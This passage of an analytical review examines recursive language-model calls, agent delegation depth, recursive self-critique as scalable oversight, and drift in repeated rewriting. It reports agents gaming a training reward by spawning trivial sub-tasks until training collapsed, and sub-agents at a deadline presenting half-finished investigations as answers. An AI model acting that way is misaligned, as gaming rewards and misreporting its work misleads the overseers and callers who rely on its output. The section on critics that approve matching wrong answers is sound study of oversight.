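However, parts of the paper are inconsistent. Its summary reports an average gain of 19.4 points over ordinary RLMs, but the gains in the individual results average 14.3. The published algorithm splits a text only if it is too long for the model's context window. Most of the test inputs were between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, and five of the nine models had windows of 128,000. With λ-RLM, those models should usually have made one ordinary call and scored nearly the same as when they read the text directly. Yet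 Llama 70B scored 34.8 on OOLONG when it read directly and 61.2 with λ-RLM. Either the experiments used a different splitting rule or something else caused the gain.

Roy and colleagues list baseline scores for Qwen3-235B reading directly of 44.0 on OOLONG, 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs and 24.0 on CodeQA, exactly the scores that Zhang and colleagues report for GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues also tested a Qwen3-235B model on OOLONG, and it scored about 30 directly and 38 as an RLM, compared with 44.0 and 56.5 in Roy and colleagues' table. Different input lengths could explain part of that gap, but three identical scores from a different model are hard to attribute to chance.

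The large gains for weak models agree with what Zhang and colleagues saw in small models that couldn't code well enough to run as RLMs. But Roy and colleagues compared different ways of controlling the recursion, and didn't vary its depth while keeping everything else the same.

### Training a model to recurse

None of the models in these comparisons had been trained to work as an RLM. Developers gave them only instructions and a programming environment.

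Training on recursive work can make depth much less of an obstacle, at least when someone specifies how to break the problem down. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* tests this with small six-layer transformers that evaluate expressions and keep only the last digit. To work out add(square(double(2)), 1), the first call asks a second for square(double(2)), which asks a third for double(2). The third call returns 4, the second returns 6 (the last digit of 16), and the first adds 1 and returns 7. The paper compares a model that saw only the text of the current call with one that saw everything written so far. Both trained on the same examples, none with more than 595 tokens of working.

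| Length of the working, compared with the longest in training | Only the current call in view | Everything in view |
|---|---|---|
| Half to equal | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The model with everything in view soon did no better than guessing a digit, which would be right 10 percent of the time. The recursive model's accuracy fell only when single calls became longer than any it had trained on. In another test, where the training examples went at most ten levels deep, the recursive model remained accurate on deeper expressions, while the other model got steadily worse.

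To find out what the failing model had learned, the researchers planted values that matched the right answer during training but not in the test. In one case, the model with the full context gave the planted value 92.7 percent of the time, while the recursive model, whose context didn't include that value, gave the right answer 87.3 percent of the time. However, both models had trained on correct splits, and neither had to decide what to delegate.

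Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained models to make that decision. Their agents write code in an environment much like an RLM's and can start copies of themselves in sequence or in parallel. The same model works at every level, and training rewards each copy for its own task as well as for the tasks it hands out. In a test called TextCraft-Synth, an agent must make an item from a recipe whose ingredients need recipes of their own. A beehive in Minecraft, for example, needs planks, and planks need logs. Easy items have two or three levels of recipes, medium ones four to six and hard ones seven to nine.

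Gandhi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medium items only, with a maximum depth of 6, and tested it with a maximum of 12. It made 88 percent of the hard items. A version trained to work alone made 20 percent, even with a window large enough for the whole task. With a window of only 8,000 tokens, the recursive agent still made 88 percent and the single agent made none. Successful runs went deeper for harder items, up to ten levels. The model is far smaller than Qwen3-Coder, so a weak model can handle depth if it has been trained to do so.

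Recipes are an unusually kind test, because each ingredient has fewer levels below it than the item it goes into. This gives every sub-task a lower rank than the task it came from, and nobody has to invent the decomposition. The other two tests were less tidy:

| | Single agent | Recursive agent | Levels below the top | Time on tasks both solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard TextCraft-Synth items | 20% | 88% | up to 10 | 2.5 times faster |
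| Oolong-Real, questions about long game transcripts | 0.203 | 0.320 | almost always 1 | 14 times slower |
| DeepDive, research questions | 24% | 40% | 2.9 on average | 18 times slower |

On Oolong-Real, the agent learned to split the transcript once and give each piece to a copy of itself, although it could have gone one level further. The single agent was fast because it had learned to search for keywords instead of reading the text. On DeepDive, each step needs the answer to the one before. For example, to find the year of a certain film, the agent must first identify a historic state, then its last ruler, then a legend about him. Only 1.6 percent of its sub-calls ran in parallel, compared with 83.9 percent on TextCraft-Synth, so recursion saved time on TextCraft-Synth but wasted it on DeepDive. The DeepDive result rests on 50 questions, of which the recursive agent answered 20 and the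 single agent 12.

Gandhi and colleagues present these results as an answer to Wang, since they show recursion working beyond one level. But the experiments compare recursion with no recursion, so an agent trained the same way but limited to one level might have done as well on DeepDive.

The inventors of RLMs have mostly used one level of recursion. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, study harnesses, the programs around a model that control what it sees and which tools it has. They use depth 1 and say it is as expressive as greater depths. This is plausible because top-level code can keep a list of pending questions in a variable and send each to an ordinary model, which reproduces a deeper tree without nested calls.

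A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained as a recursive language model (RLM) on short tasks improved on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. It also applied a method learned in one subject to another, for example using a method for ranking texts by writing style to rank mathematics problems. Coding agents that could start sub-agents, but not from within a program, did worse on dense texts. Some had learned habits that work only on short inputs, such as having sub-agents read a fixed portion of the data or writing out long lists by hand.

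Running every sub-call during training takes a lot of compute, so RLM-27B was trained on easier, artificial tasks with fake sub-calls. On eight difficult benchmarks, it scored 26.9 percent higher on average than the model it started from and used about half the tokens. The paper returns to deeper recursion at the end, where the trained RLM becomes a component that another call can use for part of a larger task. The extra depth then has a clear purpose, because the sub-call does something that an ordinary model can't do in one reading.

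### Does a stronger model benefit more?

GPT-5 gained from depth on most of Zhang and colleagues' tests while Qwen3-Coder's results were mixed, which suggests that stronger models benefit more. But recursion can also make strong models much worse on some tasks. *DAR* (2026) tested models on applying written rules, such as tax law and airline policies. GPT-5.1 answered 86.3 percent of the airline questions correctly when it read the prompt directly, and 12.5 percent as an RLM. On tax questions with a numerical answer, its score fell from 69.2 to 11.4 percent. The models that scored highest without recursion lost the most, partly because their scores had further to fall.

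On yes-or-no tax questions, GPT-5.1 scored almost the same either way, and Qwen3-Coder improved from 59.1 to 69.7 percent. A long calculation in which one rule depends on another is probably harder to divide than a list, and a numerical answer is harder to guess than a yes or no. The RLMs were also limited to 10 turns and 50 sub-calls, so some may have run out of turns or calls.

A model's willingness to delegate does not show that delegation helps. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) counted how many sub-agents current models started while working on accounting tasks. Claude Fable 5 used sub-agents in 89 percent of its runs, averaging 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used them in about one run in eight. When the researchers moved the models to another harness, the scores of the two heaviest delegators, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, changed by less than a point. Only Grok 4.5 gained more than chance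 would explain, and it delegated less often than Fable. The paper therefore attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences.

A strong model can use several levels without special training, as GPT-5 did on OOLONG-Pairs. A weaker one usually needs either training or a program that splits the task for it. For both, a second level helps when a sub-task needs splitting again, as with recipes, or when its input is too large to read at once. When splitting the task once is enough, as on Oolong-Real, even an agent that has learned to go deeper stops at one level. The published comparisons of different depths without training use models from 2025, and newer models may not have Qwen3-Coder's trouble with syntax.

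A developer who wants more thinking can also repeat the top-level call instead of adding levels. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) does this with GPT-5-mini, starting each new top-level call from what the previous one left behind. This took an average of 2.6 top-level calls per question and cost $0.315, compared with $0.125 for a single ordinary call. On one test of long transcripts, the cost rose from $0.14 to $0.44.

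### Where agents have to stop

Training can itself cause runaway delegation. Gandhi and colleagues reward an agent working on task X by

$$R(X)=s(X)+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(X_i),$$

where s is 1 for success and 0 for failure (partial credit is possible), and X₁ to Xₙ are the sub-tasks it hands out. The second term encourages agents that rarely delegate to try it. With λ = 0.4, it can never be worth more than 0.4. Gandhi and colleagues also tried rewarding the number of successful sub-tasks, without dividing by n. Ten trivial sub-tasks then earn 4 points, four times as much as solving the actual problem. The agents soon started more and more copies on easy, unnecessary work, each training step took longer, and after about 40 steps their success rate collapsed. Dividing by n prevented this, although a single pointless sub-task still earns the full 0.4.

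The simplest protection is a maximum depth. *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, a 2026 design in which every sub-agent has the same tools as its parent and can start agents of its own, stops at depth 3 by default. This limit guarantees that a run ends, but the run can still be expensive. If every agent started five others, roughly what Claude Fable 5 did per task, a depth of 3 would allow 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. Gandhi and colleagues therefore also limit the number of steps each agent can take. DAR allows at most 50 sub-calls, whatever the shape of the tree.

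*LCM* (2026), a system that manages an agent's memory with fixed procedures, has no depth limit but requires each delegated task to be narrower than the one the agent received. This rule is similar to Kennaway's demand for smaller questions and, like it, guarantees termination only if "narrower" is defined by a rank.

Commercial coding agents combine several limits. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of their source code, found five that can start sub-agents. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the model decides when to start one, what to ask and when to collect the result, up to a maximum depth. At that depth, the program removes the tools for working with other agents. In Google's Gemini CLI, each sub-agent has a limited number of turns and a deadline. OpenCode restricts what a sub-agent may do and gives different tools to agents that plan, explore or build.

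These systems also differ in what happens at the limit. An RLM at its maximum depth can still make a call, but the call goes to an ordinary model, which has no variable to search and must answer from whatever fits in its window. An agent in Codex CLI has to finish the task alone with its remaining tools. Both resemble Vaniver's countdown when it reaches 0. When the deadline passes in Gemini CLI, the sub-agent gets one final turn to produce an output. This saves work that a sudden stop would discard, but the sub-agent can then present a half-finished investigation as an answer. The agent that called it can't tell that the investigation was unfinished unless the sub-agent reports that time ran out.

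## What happens when models repeatedly judge or rewrite their own output?

A consultation scheme can also run as a chain, in which each call takes the previous call's output and produces something of the same kind, such as a critique of a critique or a redraft of a draft. The inputs don't have to get smaller, as they must when a caller splits a question, so the chain ends only if someone fixes the number of rounds or stops it when the text no longer changes.

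### Critiques of critiques

People who train AI systems often assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose that checking a critique is also easier than writing one, and that each further level is easier again. A long proof may be hard to review, for example, but a critique of it has already picked out the important steps.

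In their scheme, two people answer a question and explain their reasoning. A first-level critic reads the question and both responses, then writes a critique that ends with the critic's own answer. Someone at the second level reads the question, both responses and two first-level critiques, and someone at the third level also reads two second-level critiques. A person at level n therefore reads the original question and 2n other texts.

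Wen and colleagues tested this on 32 graduates, with 64 multiple-choice questions of each type and up to 20 minutes per question at each stage. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Questions | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Majority of five direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 |
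| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 |

The last column is the fair comparison, because a critique of critiques also takes five people's work. The advantage of critiquing critiques over voting ranges from 1.6 points, or one question, on the figure puzzles to 8.8 points in mathematics. A third level, tried on two types of question, gave four more right answers in English and two more in mathematics.

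The English questions also took less time at higher levels, although people had more to read. They took 14.2 minutes at the third level, compared with 18.4 for a direct answer. This supports the claim that the work gets easier. But everyone could still try to solve the question themselves, with up to six other opinions to help. An overseer may face questions that nobody at any level can answer.

### When a model writes the critiques

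The next experiment came closer to that situation. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model answered harder questions and criticised their own answers, and people judged only each model's latest output.

| Questions and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
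| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People who did worse than the model alone were more accurate than the output they were judging in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 8.6 points. This is encouraging for oversight, but the last column gives little support for deeper recursion. Its values are lower than those in the previous column in three of the four rows, and if each set again had 64 questions, all four differences are between one and five answers.

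Wen and colleagues also left out every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, because a critic who receives identical answers has nothing to compare. But this excludes the cases that should worry an overseer most, where the model makes the same mistake every time.

When models did all the work, critiques at any level usually failed to beat the first response. Wen and colleagues suggest that current models may have only a limited ability to criticise their own work. They judged Qwen2.5 14B better at higher-level critiques than Gemma 2 9B, and think the difference may lie in how well each model picks out the right answer when it receives one right and one wrong. The table gives the percentage of right answers from these two small 2024 models at levels 1, 2 and 3, depending on what the critic received:

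| The two inputs | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3, 89.8, 92.8 | 98.4, 97.1, 98.9 |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3, 46.5, 51.1 | 55.5, 55.7, 52.3 |
| Both wrong | 13.6, 4.8, 2.7 | 1.1, 1.6, 1.3 |

A short calculation shows why such a critic adds so little. Suppose each input is right with probability p, independently of the other. If the critic accepts whatever the inputs agree on and tosses a coin when they differ, its accuracy is

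$$p^2+\tfrac12\cdot 2p(1-p)=p .$$

So adding a level of critique changes nothing. Qwen's critic did slightly better than chance. Based on its figures, if 31.7 percent of inputs are right, as on a set of hard mathematics problems, 34.4 percent of critiques should be right. The measured figure was 34.6 percent, though such close agreement is probably partly luck.

The bottom row matters more for oversight. Once two wrong answers agree, Qwen's critic corrects them about 1% of the time, and higher levels do no better. Gemma's critic gets worse at correcting them with each level. For both models, further critiques only add more agreement.

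### Correcting the same answer again

A model can also revise a single answer many times. *Contextual Drag* (2026) compared this with a majority vote among answers produced from scratch, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Voting became steadily more accurate with more answers, while revision became less accurate with each round. GPT-OSS-20B was among the worst affected of the models tested, so others may decline less. The paper attributes the decline to errors in earlier attempts, which make similar errors more likely in the next.

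*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found more mixed results for free-text answers. Changes in the first round or two were often improvements, but in later rounds the model edited too much or strayed from the question, and harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that merely asking a model "Are you sure?" can make it less truthful and more overconfident.

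This rise and fall doesn't require the model to behave strangely. Suppose that in each round it spoils a share a of its right answers and repairs a share b of its wrong ones. The two effects balance when the proportion of right answers is

$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are right at the start, and each round the model spoils 2 percent of the right answers (a) and repairs 10 percent of the wrong ones (b). The first round repairs 50 answers and spoils 10. As right answers accumulate, the model has more to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair, and accuracy levels off at 83 percent. If only hard mistakes then remain and b falls to 1 percent, accuracy starts to decline towards 33 percent.

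During this decline, fewer than 2 percent of the answers change in any round, so someone who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the process had settled on the right answers. Stability depends on how small a and b are, while accuracy depends on the ratio between them. Halving both makes the answers twice as stable but leaves the balance unchanged. Stability is therefore evidence of correctness only if the overseer also knows that the model repairs mistakes more readily than it makes them.

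### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had copies of a language model pass a text along a chain 50 times. They used six models and 20 starting texts, and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it.

They were looking for attractors. An attractor is a state, or a small set of states, that a repeated process approaches from many different starting points. To find one, they measured a property of each text, such as its difficulty in years of schooling, and fitted a straight line that predicts its value at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

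$$\text{final}=I+s\cdot\text{initial}.$$

The attractor's position is I/(1 − s), the value that the line leaves unchanged, and its strength is 1 − s. If I is 9 and s is 0.25, the position is 12 and the strength is 0.75. A text that starts at difficulty 20 is then at 14 after 50 rounds and would be at 12.5 after another 50. A text that starts at 8 is at 11 after the first 50 rounds.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. The strongest were for toxicity, which soon fell to almost zero whatever the starting text. Attraction was weakest when models had to rephrase the text and strongest when they could continue it freely.

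Strength measures how much information a chain loses about its starting point, so it can be high even when chains end in different places. If 50 rounds erased every trace of the original but scattered the results at random, s would be 0 and the strength would be 1, the maximum.

A test of one round can also mislead. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first round, but Llama3-8B's was much less toxic after nine.

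### How a lorry driver's fine became a car's compensation

Perez and colleagues measured style, but a text can become more polite without becoming false. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured changes in factual content in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had small open-weight models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the individual statements in each version with the original.

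In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated the item into Thai and back. After 10 rounds, in the translation, a bus was fined $50,000 because a rock fell off it. After 50, the bus received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it. After 100, a small car received the compensation. The sentences stayed grammatical, so a reader without the original would have had little reason to suspect that the roles had reversed.

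When translating news articles, Llama lost facts four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Chains that passed through several languages in each round also lost facts quickly. In chains that used both French and Thai, with two models sharing the work at random, the factual score was 0.063 after 10 rounds and 0.04 after 100, where 1 would mean that every statement matched the original. Almost all the loss came in the first 10 rounds, and the score then levelled off because there was little left to lose.

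### One final version, or two

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase sentences for 15 rounds. The number of possible paraphrases is huge, but the models soon alternated between two groups of similar versions. In one example, GPT-4o-mini was rewriting a sentence about the filibuster, a way of delaying votes in the US Senate:

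| Round | What the filibuster is | What it stops 51 senators from doing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | a safeguard | dominating the minority |
| 8 | a protection | overpowering the minority |
| 9 | a safeguard | dominating the minority |

This is a two-step cycle, like the alternation between 351 × 5019 and 5019 × 351. Wang and colleagues measured it by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier. A score of 1 means the two are identical, and GPT-4o scored 0.81. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone isn't enough to establish that there are two versions. They also compared all the rounds with each other and found that odd rounds resembled other odd rounds and even rounds resembled other even rounds, which is evidence of two alternating versions.

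The model falls into this cycle because the instruction to paraphrase rules out leaving the text unchanged, and the previous version is already a good paraphrase of the current one. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required a paraphrase that differed from both, it cycled through three versions.

If the model may leave the text alone, it can reach a fixed point. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 improve 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers over ten rounds. (They aren't the Wu and colleagues who summarised novels.) At temperature 0, the setting that leaves least to chance in the choice of words, every abstract reached a round with no changes, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94 percent did so, but 44 percent of the abstracts still changed in the last round. The average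 size of the edits at the default temperature followed

$$\Delta_t\approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t}+0.007 .$$

The changes amount to about 6.6 percent of the text in the first round, 3.0 percent in the second and 1.6 percent in the third, with a floor of 0.7 percent made up of small edits such as punctuation.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compared three versions of ten abstracts, chose the final one every time and reported no change of meaning. The rewriting was plausibly harmless here, although ten abstracts and one AI judge aren't much evidence. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping once the edits stay small, which is a sensible way to save money. But small edits don't show that an abstract is correct, because the instructions told GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim and number. A model that followed them perfectly would keep a wrong number from the original abstract through all ten rounds, and the text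 would settle just as quickly.

### Two copies with nothing to do

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes 200 conversations of 30 turns each between two copies of the model, with no set task. In 90 to 100 percent of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

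Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that a bias too slight to notice in one reply grows when each reply builds on the last. This is plausible arithmetically. If spiritual language starts as one word in a thousand and its share grows by 20 percent each turn, it makes up less than half a percent of the text after seven turns and 24 percent after 30. When Anthropic let copies of Claude end the conversation, the copies did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual material appeared.

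Later Claude models still settle on recurring subjects, though different and less strange ones. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common main topic in 200 such conversations per model. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was performativity, in about 46 percent of conversations, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself, in about 50 percent. According to *Section 7* of the same summary, half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, and 55 percent ended in coherent loops of discussion about the conversation itself.

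Repetitive user input has a similar effect. When a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only "hi", Anthropic observed about seven turns of confused replies, then stories, fun facts or newsletters that grew more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually the replies shrank to a single emoji or "hi".

A set topic doesn't prevent this kind of convergence. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for its topic. When a model debated itself, its final replies formed a distinct cluster. This also happened when both copies had neutral roles. When different models debated, their replies became more alike, but some models shifted more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners,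 which picked up its habit of commenting on the discussion, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. An AI overseer that talks at length with the model it is checking might shift in the same way, though adopting a partner's style is a much smaller failure than adopting its conclusions.

### What reduced the drift

Lowering the temperature helped preserve facts. When Llama translated through French at a temperature near zero, it lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then almost none. At a temperature of 1, it kept losing them. But a low temperature only slows the damage, because the model can't recover a lost fact. Temperature made little difference to the paraphrase cycle. When Wang and colleagues raised it, the output kept alternating until it became nonsense.

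Tighter instructions helped more consistently. Mohamed and colleagues found that telling the model not to add, omit or change any detail preserved more of the original than simply asking it to translate. In Anthropic's automated tests, which gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, the model reached the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of conversations. Multiple-choice options remove drift altogether because the model can't invent a new answer, but *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* found that models then tend to keep their first choice even if it is wrong.

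Mixing models was less reliable. Wang and colleagues alternated between four models and still got the two-step cycle. In the translation chains, Llama and Mistral together lost more facts than either did alone when translating through French. When translating through Thai, the pair did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone.

The most obvious protection is to give the model the original text again in every round, but none of these rewriting experiments tested it. Mohamed and colleagues passed on only the latest version, and GPT-5.5 received the paper's title each time but not the first draft. Including the original would probably have prevented the error about the lorry driver, because any later call could have compared the latest version with the original, which didn't mention a bus.

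But the critics in Wen and colleagues' experiment could see the original question, and they still approved almost every pair of matching wrong answers. Having the source available helps only if the model checks the answer against it instead of against the other answers. A model can do this for a translation by comparing two texts, but for a hard question it has to solve the problem again. The results from *Contextual Drag* suggest that a model does this better when it can't see its earlier attempts.
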